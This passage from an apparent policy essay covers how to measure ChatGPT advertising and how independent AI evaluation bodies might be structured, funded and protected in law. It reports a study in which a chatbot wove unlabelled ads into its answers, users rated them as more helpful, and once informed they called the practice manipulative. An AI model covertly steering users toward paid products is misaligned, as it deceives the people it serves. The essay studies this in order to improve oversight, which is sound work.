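OpenAI counts the views and clicks itself and gives advertisers the totals, which at first were nearly all they got. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads will soon reach more users* reported that two agency executives working with early advertisers couldn't yet prove the ads had produced any business results. Some advertisers saw click rates as low as 0.91%, compared with a benchmark of 6.4% for Google search, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain*. Clicks are a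 poor measure of the extra sales an ad causes, because they miss people who see the ad and buy a week later without clicking, and they include people who were about to visit the shop anyway.

OpenAI introduced a pixel to connect ads with purchases. Advertisers put this piece of code on their websites to report sales to OpenAI. In *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue*, BlueAlpha counted roughly 5,800 live pixels in mid-June and complained that no third party verified what they reported. BlueAlpha has a commercial interest in the complaint, but the point is fair. AdNews ran a headline that month claiming that ChatGPT ads had closed the measurement gap, which was true only of tracking.

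OpenAI has since added ten attribution partners, outside firms that decide which ads get credit for a sale. It is also exploring experiments with Haus, Measured and WorkMagic that could measure incremental sales by comparing regions with and without ads. WorkMagic found a statistically significant lift of this kind for Dose. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* reports that new customers made 67% of the incremental purchases but doesn't give the size of the lift, so readers can't tell whether the ads earned back their cost. In Lewis and Rao's typical campaign, a lift of 20 cents per person could be statistically significant in a large enough experiment, but the retailer would earn only 10 cents per person from ads that cost 14 cents.

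The other published successes are harder to interpret. OpenAI mentions an online shop that got a threefold return on its ad spending over 28 days. If this means $3 in sales for each $1 of ads, and the shop keeps 30% of each sale, it earned 90 cents per dollar of ads and lost 10 cents, even if the ads caused every sale. If it keeps 50% but the ads caused only half the sales, it earned 75 cents. Another measurement firm, Triple Whale, found that 93% of the visitors whom ChatGPT ads sent to the retailer Portland Leather were new, but some of them might have visited without the ads.

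ChatGPT may be especially prone to the selection problem that statisticians at Facebook could not overcome. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what a user intends over several messages before an auction decides the ad. Someone who has spent ten messages comparing running shoes will probably buy a pair this week, with or without an ad. As the system gets better at finding such people, ads will get credit for more sales they didn't cause. In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, OpenAI says it also uses the purchase data it collects for measurement to improve how it matches ads to users.

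Two other firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, are developing pilots to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards keep ads out of unsuitable conversations. The Integral Ad Science pilot is limited to handpicked advertisers and has no date for wider access, according to *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026). These checks mainly protect brands from embarrassment. They could also help users, for example by identifying ads beside conversations with people in distress, but only if the firms publish their findings.

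For the third question, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own statements. In a March post, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that people rarely dismissed the ads. In an August post, it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had stayed strong. Neither post defines these measures or gives a figure.

### What users notice

A stable trust score is reassuring only if users would notice a problem. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this at the University of Michigan in *GenAI Advertising*, using a chatbot that put ads in its answers. The software sorted each request into one of 576 topics, built a profile of the user from the chat, picked a product from a list for that topic and prompted the language model to work it into the reply. The researchers assigned 179 people to a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads.

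Even when the ads were labeled, 49% of people didn't notice any. That figure is consistent with 29 people out of 59, so the share in a larger population could plausibly be from 36% to 62%. Many people noticed products in the answers but didn't think of them as advertising. Very few clicked on the label, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead.

People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, so a company that relied on user ratings would have concluded that hidden advertising improved its product. When the ads were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Once they knew what the chatbot had been doing, they called the practice manipulative.

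ChatGPT's ads are different because OpenAI puts them in a separate box and says they don't affect the answer, so it may not be true that half of ChatGPT's users miss them. The experiment also lasted no more than 30 minutes and didn't measure whether anyone bought anything or regretted it. Its most useful lesson for a measurement institution is that satisfaction scores can go up when users are being misled.

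Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, expect companies to blend ads into answers in future. A coding assistant could recommend paid software over a free alternative, for instance. Checking such ads is harder than checking a television commercial, because every user gets a different text and an inspector may never see the same one twice. Wu and Bao call for auditing practices and benchmarks, and propose a minimum standard for quality:

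U(answer with ads) ≥ α × U(answer without ads)

U is a score for how useful an answer is, and α is a number up to 1 that sets how much loss is acceptable. If answers without ads average 8 out of 10 and α is 0.95, answers with ads must average at least 7.6. Tang and colleagues' results show why U shouldn't come from users' ratings alone. It would be safer to have experts rate the answers without knowing which contain ads, and check whether the recommended product is a good one for the price.

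### A study with the company's help

If OpenAI cooperated, an outside body could answer the second and third questions with two randomised experiments. ChatGPT shows ads only to logged-in users, so the experimenters could keep each person in the same group on a phone and a laptop.

The first experiment would measure incremental sales. It would copy Facebook's method of showing the control group the runner-up's ad, but the outside body would randomly assign people to groups and receive purchase records directly from the advertisers. It would then pool results across advertisers. If 25 similar retailers each ran an experiment with 720,000 people in each group, the pooled data would have 18 million observations per group, enough to distinguish an average return of 25% from breaking even. This wouldn't require 36 million different people, because the same person could take part in several retailers'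 experiments. Future advertisers could use the average to estimate their own returns, although it wouldn't show whether any one retailer's ads had been profitable.

The second experiment would measure how ads affect users by removing all ads for a random 1% of eligible users for three months. Their message allowance would need to stay the same. Comparing users who turned ads off with everyone else wouldn't work, because those users chose to do so and also get fewer messages. If ad revenue stayed at August's level, OpenAI would lose about $2.5 million.

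The outside body would then survey a random sample from both groups. It could ask what people bought recently, what they paid, what they returned and whether they would buy the same thing again. If 10% of people without ads and 11% of people with them report a purchase they regret, about 15,000 replies from each group would be enough to detect the difference. The sales experiment needs far more people, because spending varies much more than a yes or no answer does. The survey should include people who bought nothing. Ads may change who buys, so the buyers in one group may not be comparable to the buyers in the other.

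The body would file its analysis plan in advance. OpenAI would log every change to the ad system during the study, because in the 2020 election study a change to the product partway through was discovered only later.

### A study without the company's help

Advertisers can already choose where in the country their ChatGPT ads appear, so an outside body could run a regional experiment with willing advertisers and no data from OpenAI. The ads would run in a randomly chosen half of the 210 American media markets, the areas that television advertisers use, and the outside body would compare the advertisers' sales in the two halves. Economists have used the same markets to test eBay's search advertising. They found that ads on searches for eBay's own name brought no measurable short-term benefit, because people looking for eBay found it anyway.

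The weakness of this design is its imprecision. Suppose sales in each market vary by 5% for unrelated reasons, even after adjusting for past sales. With 105 markets in each group, the experiment can detect a change of about 1.9%, according to the same sample-size formula. The 35-cent effect in Lewis and Rao's example is a 5% increase among people who saw the ads. If ChatGPT ads have the same effect but only a tenth of an advertiser's customers see them, its sales in a market will rise by 0.5%, and the experiment will probably miss the increase. The body would have to recruit advertisers willing to spend heavily on ChatGPT ads for a few weeks, or pool results from many advertisers.

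Outsiders can also test OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers. Advertisers would buy ads in randomly chosen weeks, and testers would ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions every week and record the share of ordinary answers that named each brand. If buying ads raised that share from 30% to 35%, about 1,400 independent conversations in weeks with ads and 1,400 in weeks without them would be enough to detect the change. The testers should spread the conversations over many brands and weeks, because news about a brand could affect the results in any one week. Finding no difference would be good evidence for the promise, although ads could still affect the tone of answers, or answers on topics that nobody tested.

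Finally, researchers could use a browser-extension panel, like those used to study search and shopping, to hide ChatGPT's ads from half of the volunteers. With 2,500 people in each group, they could detect only effects on spending of about $6 a person or more, 17 times the effect in Lewis and Rao's example. With the same panel, they could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points in the answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether people could tell which parts of the page were advertising. They could therefore test a new label design before a regulator made it compulsory. If the European Commission designates ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, researchers could also request OpenAI's data on whether users notice the ads.

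## Choosing a legal form for an AI measurement body

A group that tests ChatGPT's ads with volunteers and a browser extension can be an ordinary charity or university team. A body that wants to examine unreleased models, or to produce findings that carry legal weight, needs a legal form that developers and governments must respect. Proposals for such a body differ on who appoints the evaluators, who pays them, who assigns their work, what access they are entitled to, who may publish the results, and what happens after a bad finding.

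### Government institutes

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI. They wanted officials to track what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so that lawmakers wouldn't have to wait for a scandal or rely on companies for the facts. They suggested modest pilot projects, such as checking which groups of people AI datasets leave out or holding contests to find weaknesses in widely used image-recognition systems.

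Britain and the United States each set up an institute in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. Both concentrate on dangerous abilities and security flaws, so they do only part of what Whittlestone and Clark proposed.

Neither institute has a general legal right to see an unreleased model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The order left the government's other powers, such as export controls, in place, but a developer that disliked a CAISI report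 could still refuse further tests.

Low government pay is another weakness. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most US government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

### A federally funded research centre

The Federation proposes a National AI Laboratory, set up as a federally funded research and development centre. In such a centre, a private organisation runs a laboratory under a long-term agreement with a government agency. The best-known example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA. The agency sets the goals and the laboratory mostly decides how to reach them. Because the staff are not civil servants, the laboratory can pay them more.

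The Department of Commerce would sponsor the AI laboratory and choose its operator. A small version with a few dozen researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation of American Scientists compares the full version with the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement.

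Higher pay would help, but the laboratory would still depend on its sponsor. US procurement rules limit these agreements to five years at a time, so the operator would need the department that received its findings to renew the agreement. The rules also give such centres unusual access to government data, but not to a developer's models.

The proposed duties are a bigger problem because the laboratory would both evaluate models and support the export of American AI. Suppose Commerce, the laboratory's sponsor, was promoting an American company's medical chatbot abroad when the laboratory found that the chatbot leaked patient records. The finding would help patients but hurt the department's sales campaign. Commerce could reduce this conflict by giving the export work to another office and letting the laboratory publish its evaluations without the department's approval.

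### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a licensed private body that checks whether an AI system meets stated requirements. A November 2026 paper by Kalkar and colleagues describes how a system of these organisations could work.

An oversight body, which need not be part of government, would license organisations for particular kinds of evaluation, so a licence to evaluate classroom tutors wouldn't cover cyberattacks. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from AI developers and, later, from other companies that use AI. Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan that named the system version, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee of the fund would choose among the bids, considering competence before price. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a skill, but it could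 not choose its own evaluator.

The fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the findings. If the developer refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator could order it to. If the developer still refused, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer couldn't pass by withholding it. The oversight body would recheck a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints.

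This plan contains most of what worked in Gujarat, although a committee would choose the evaluators instead of drawing lots. Its weakness is that the full report would go only to the developer, the oversight body and, if someone had to act on it, a regulator or court. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits, plus anonymous trends across many evaluations. A parent could learn that a tutoring chatbot had passed, but not how often it gave a child a wrong answer, and other researchers couldn't check the work. A measurement institution would need to publish the full report, with only narrow redactions.

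The plan also needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, bodies to certify individual evaluators and institutions to validate their methods. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that these mostly don't exist yet.

### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, oversee them, assign them to developers, and help new firms enter the market. Voluntary fees from AI companies would fund it.

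The idea borrows from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board's fees are compulsory, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget. But public companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so neutral assignment would go further than American accounting has. Optional fees would be weaker than the board's compulsory ones, because a developer that expected a bad report could choose not to join.

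### An industry-funded body under supervision

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who fund it, and the SEC supervises it. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The body would still need a rule for models that did badly on the tests, because the condition would only require taking part.

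FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because the public members' interests can shift over time. They propose separating three jobs and funding them differently. Only funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as safe. Developers could pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology, would do the evaluations. Developers would also commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

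The comparison with FINRA fails on secrecy, because a report on how a model could attack a power grid might contain national secrets, while an examination of a stockbroker doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues want rules set in advance for three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details. Without such rules, officials could classify more and more of the body's work.

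| | Government institute | Federally funded centre | Licensed organisations | Clearinghouse | Supervised industry body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluators? | Ministers or officials | An operator that Commerce selects | An oversight body licenses them | The clearinghouse accredits them | A board, with a public majority if it copies FINRA |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Companies, by law | Companies that opt in | The AI industry |
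| Who assigns the work? | The institute | Commerce sets goals and the centre chooses methods | A committee of the fund | The clearinghouse | The body itself |
| What access is guaranteed? | None | Government data, but no company's models | What the evaluation needs, with binding arbitration | None from companies that stay out | Up to 30 days before release, once taking part is compulsory |
| Who may publish? | The institute, within its agreements with developers | Its researchers, within security limits | A short public statement; the full report stays confidential | The accreditation rules would have to decide | Public ratings with confidential details, in Nguyen and colleagues' design |
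| What follows from a bad finding? | The developer may fix the fault | Commerce could use it in export controls or purchasing rules | Correction and retesting; regulators and courts decide the rest | Customers or regulators would have to act | Not settled |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies promised: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board of directors. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

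*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, which came later. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

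So each company will hire its auditor a month before the standards for the audit are due. The company will also write those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully report that it had met all of them even if they were weak. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the December deadline with evaluators they have already named.

### State, federal and European law

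| Law or code | What it means for outside evaluators | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers must say how they use outside evaluators, but needn't hire any | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations can earn an official designation; developers needn't use them | Designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register before doing certain audits | January 1, 2029 |
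| New York RAISE Act | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents; no compulsory outside audit | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must have an outside audit every year | From 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state may approve up to five organisations in a pilot | Enacted May 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators | Published July 2025 |

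The Illinois law is the only American one in the table that requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers that hire them, and the audits cover only catastrophic risks. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. That office could become a public source of measurements if the state gave it enough technical staff.

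Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate those models. The voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, which normally includes tests by outside evaluators. A company that has signed the code can skip these tests if its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it searches publicly and can't find a qualified evaluator.

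The European Commission is now working out what "qualified" should mean. In July 2026 its AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their skills and their independence. The system is not final. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. A strict scoring system would exclude evaluators who depend on developers. But if only a handful of organisations scored well enough, more developers could say they had searched and found nobody. The Commission could prevent this by publishing a list of qualified evaluators who have time to take on work.

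Among the proposals before Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISI license evaluators to audit frontier models twice a year. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by evaluators that the Department of Commerce licenses. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a model about every two months, so a developer could release about three models between assessments.

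Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Kalkar and colleagues give the threshold as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A finding that a chatbot regularly missed suicidal hints from teenagers would therefore trigger no government action under the bill. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

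Without licences, new evaluators could start work more easily, but no public body would check an evaluator's competence or its ties to a developer before that developer hired it.

### When developers choose their own auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess only a few of them. The accord does leave these points undefined, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules.

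Developers can reply that they have to trust anyone who sees their most valuable secrets. This is a fair reason to let them reject an evaluator with poor security or a tie to a competitor, but it doesn't require letting them choose their favorite. Commercial arbitration often solves a similar problem with a list of names from which each side may strike a few. If ten evaluators were qualified, a developer could strike two, and a neutral office could draw one of the remaining eight at random. The six companies in the accord could start this without a new law.

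With only four qualified evaluators, the same rule would leave two to draw from. Neutral assignment also has to cover the scope of the audit, because a developer that can limit the audit to its three best-run departments still has most of the control it wants, even if it can't choose its auditor.

### Licences and small critical groups

California's AB 1405 bars unregistered people from doing "covered" AI audits from January 1, 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The ban therefore probably doesn't apply to a small charity that opens a chatbot account, sends 4,000 prompts and publishes the failures.

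Lawmakers elsewhere should copy that distinction. Licensing is useful for audits that companies rely on to show they have obeyed the law, but it is harmful to require a licence of critics who want to publish a test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, for example, can buy and crash-test cars without anyone's permission.

Small groups would still be at some disadvantage, because licensed bodies would get the work with the best access. If accreditation cost $150,000 a year in staff time and fees, it would take 15% of a $1 million budget but only 0.15% of a $100 million one. Large consulting firms that also want other business from developers could afford it most easily. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* lists a greater range of perspectives and expertise among the possible benefits of outside assessment. An expensive licence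 would make that benefit harder to achieve.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the cost down. A small evaluator could show written procedures and declarations of interests instead of employing a compliance team. Specialists could join a larger group in which one organisation is responsible for the result. The fund would also give grants to new entrants and keep grant decisions separate from licensing.

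These measures deal with cost, but they don't protect applicants from hostility. Established evaluators often help write accreditation standards, and they may come to regard their own methods as the only sound ones. An accreditor could also find a technical reason to reject a group that had embarrassed a powerful developer. The rules should require written reasons, a deadline for each decision and an appeal to people who don't compete with the applicant.

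A new body could also publish tests of public products as an ordinary nonprofit and apply for designation only for work that needs confidential access. If it lost the designation, it could still publish those tests.

### Pressure from governments

In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the report as proof that American AI dominates. CAISI may well have been right, but readers can't be sure it would have published the opposite result as readily, because Lutnick, who oversees it, was trying to sell American AI.

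The Federation of American Scientists expects this kind of pressure to grow. It cites the Supreme Court's decisions in *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies when a law is unclear, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. It proposes that a government clearinghouse supervise private evaluators instead of running the tests itself.

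Having a clearinghouse accredit and assign auditors adds some distance but doesn't remove the political pressure. A president who can dismiss the head of the clearinghouse can influence which auditors it accredits and where it sends them. An auditor that might lose its accreditation has the same reason to be careful as one that might lose a client. The law could give the head the same protection as Canada's chief statistician and let the clearinghouse withdraw accreditation only for stated faults, with an appeal to a court. In the United States, the courts may not uphold limits on the president's power to dismiss officials, so a nongovernmental body would be safer. ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees, has published criteria, expert reviewers and formal appeals without being part of the government.

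Having institutes in several countries test the same models is another protection, and it doesn't depend on any one constitution. The UK institute has no reason to protect American export sales, and the European AI Office has legal powers of its own. If CAISI and the UK institute ran the same tests on the same model and published separately, neither government could easily hide a bad result. Both governments might want the same answer, for example to avoid a quarrel with a company about to build data centres in both countries. University and nonprofit evaluators would then be the remaining check.

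### Legitimacy without restraint

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "police yourselves". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. No external auditor had yet examined anything under the accord. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also signed the accord, called it only "a start".

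Critics of voluntary evaluation worry that a company gets credit for inviting outside evaluators in, and lawmakers feel less need to act, while the company can still ignore what the evaluators find. An evaluator that takes part lends its reputation to this arrangement.

Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that someone has to develop the methods before a law can require them. Voluntary tests have also led developers to fix faults. And ratings can change an industry without legal force if buyers pay attention to them, as car buyers did with crash tests. But choosing a different product doesn't protect people from a cyberattack that someone else's AI model makes possible. Voluntary ratings are therefore more promising as a way to reduce harm to a product's own users than harm to everyone else.

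Compulsory audits can fail in the same way. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires employers to commission bias audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues looked for audit reports from 391 employers and found 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 had broken it. An employer could also keep a bad audit result from the public by dropping the tool or deciding that the law didn't apply.

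A voluntary arrangement can bind those who join it. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions that has since become the International Accord. No law required them to sign, but once they had, independent inspectors published reports on their factories, and the brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand settled such a case for $2.3 million.

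A funder can also bind itself by giving money irrevocably. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund about six years of its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals about posts on its platforms. Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. But it can refuse to add more, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, so the protection weakens as the trust runs down.

The White House accord has none of these features. An evaluator invited to work under it could ask for some of them in its own contract, such as several years of funding in advance and binding arbitration. If the company refused, the evaluator would probably do more good by declining the work and explaining why.

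### A pass as a legal shield

Under Connecticut's pilot, companies whose systems pass an evaluation can get what the law calls "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If someone sues over an injury, the company can cite the pass as evidence that it took reasonable care. An early version of California's SB 813 would have gone further and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims.

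A reward like this gives developers a reason to volunteer for evaluation, which is valuable where no law requires it. But it can also weaken their incentive to be careful. Suppose a $10 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%, reducing the expected damage by $20 million. A developer liable for all the damage will buy the safeguard. But if passing the evaluation makes the developer 60% less likely to have to pay, the safeguard saves it only $8 million, so skipping the safeguard is cheaper.

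The shield does no harm in this example if the evaluator refuses to pass a system without the safeguard. That outcome depends on the quality of the test, and tests of AI are still poor in many areas. A pass from a weak test could leave injured people worse off than no test, because the company would have an official-looking certificate and they might not have access to the full report behind it.

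In American law, federal approval protects some products from injury lawsuits more than others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state injury claims about the safety of medical devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sue over the drug's warning label, even though the agency had approved the label. The drug decision is the better precedent for AI, because a company can learn about new dangers long after an approval, and the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to act on them. This threat is even more necessary when a developer changes its model every two months.

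If lawmakers do give a pass some weight in court, they could limit that weight in three ways. The pass should count only for the version and use that the evaluator tested. The injured person should get the full report. Failed evaluations should be as admissible as successful ones, so that a company can't collect several evaluations and show the court only the best.

The evaluator may also want protection from lawsuits. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would make licensed evaluators immune except for willful misconduct. Some immunity is sensible, because a developer could otherwise sue to silence a small evaluator that had published an accurate but damaging report. But if immunity also covered careless work, evaluators would have much less to lose from wrongly passing a system. A better rule would protect evaluators from developers who sue over honest findings, but let people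 who were hurt after relying on a negligent report recover damages. Evaluators would need insurance against such claims, which would give insurers a reason to check their work.
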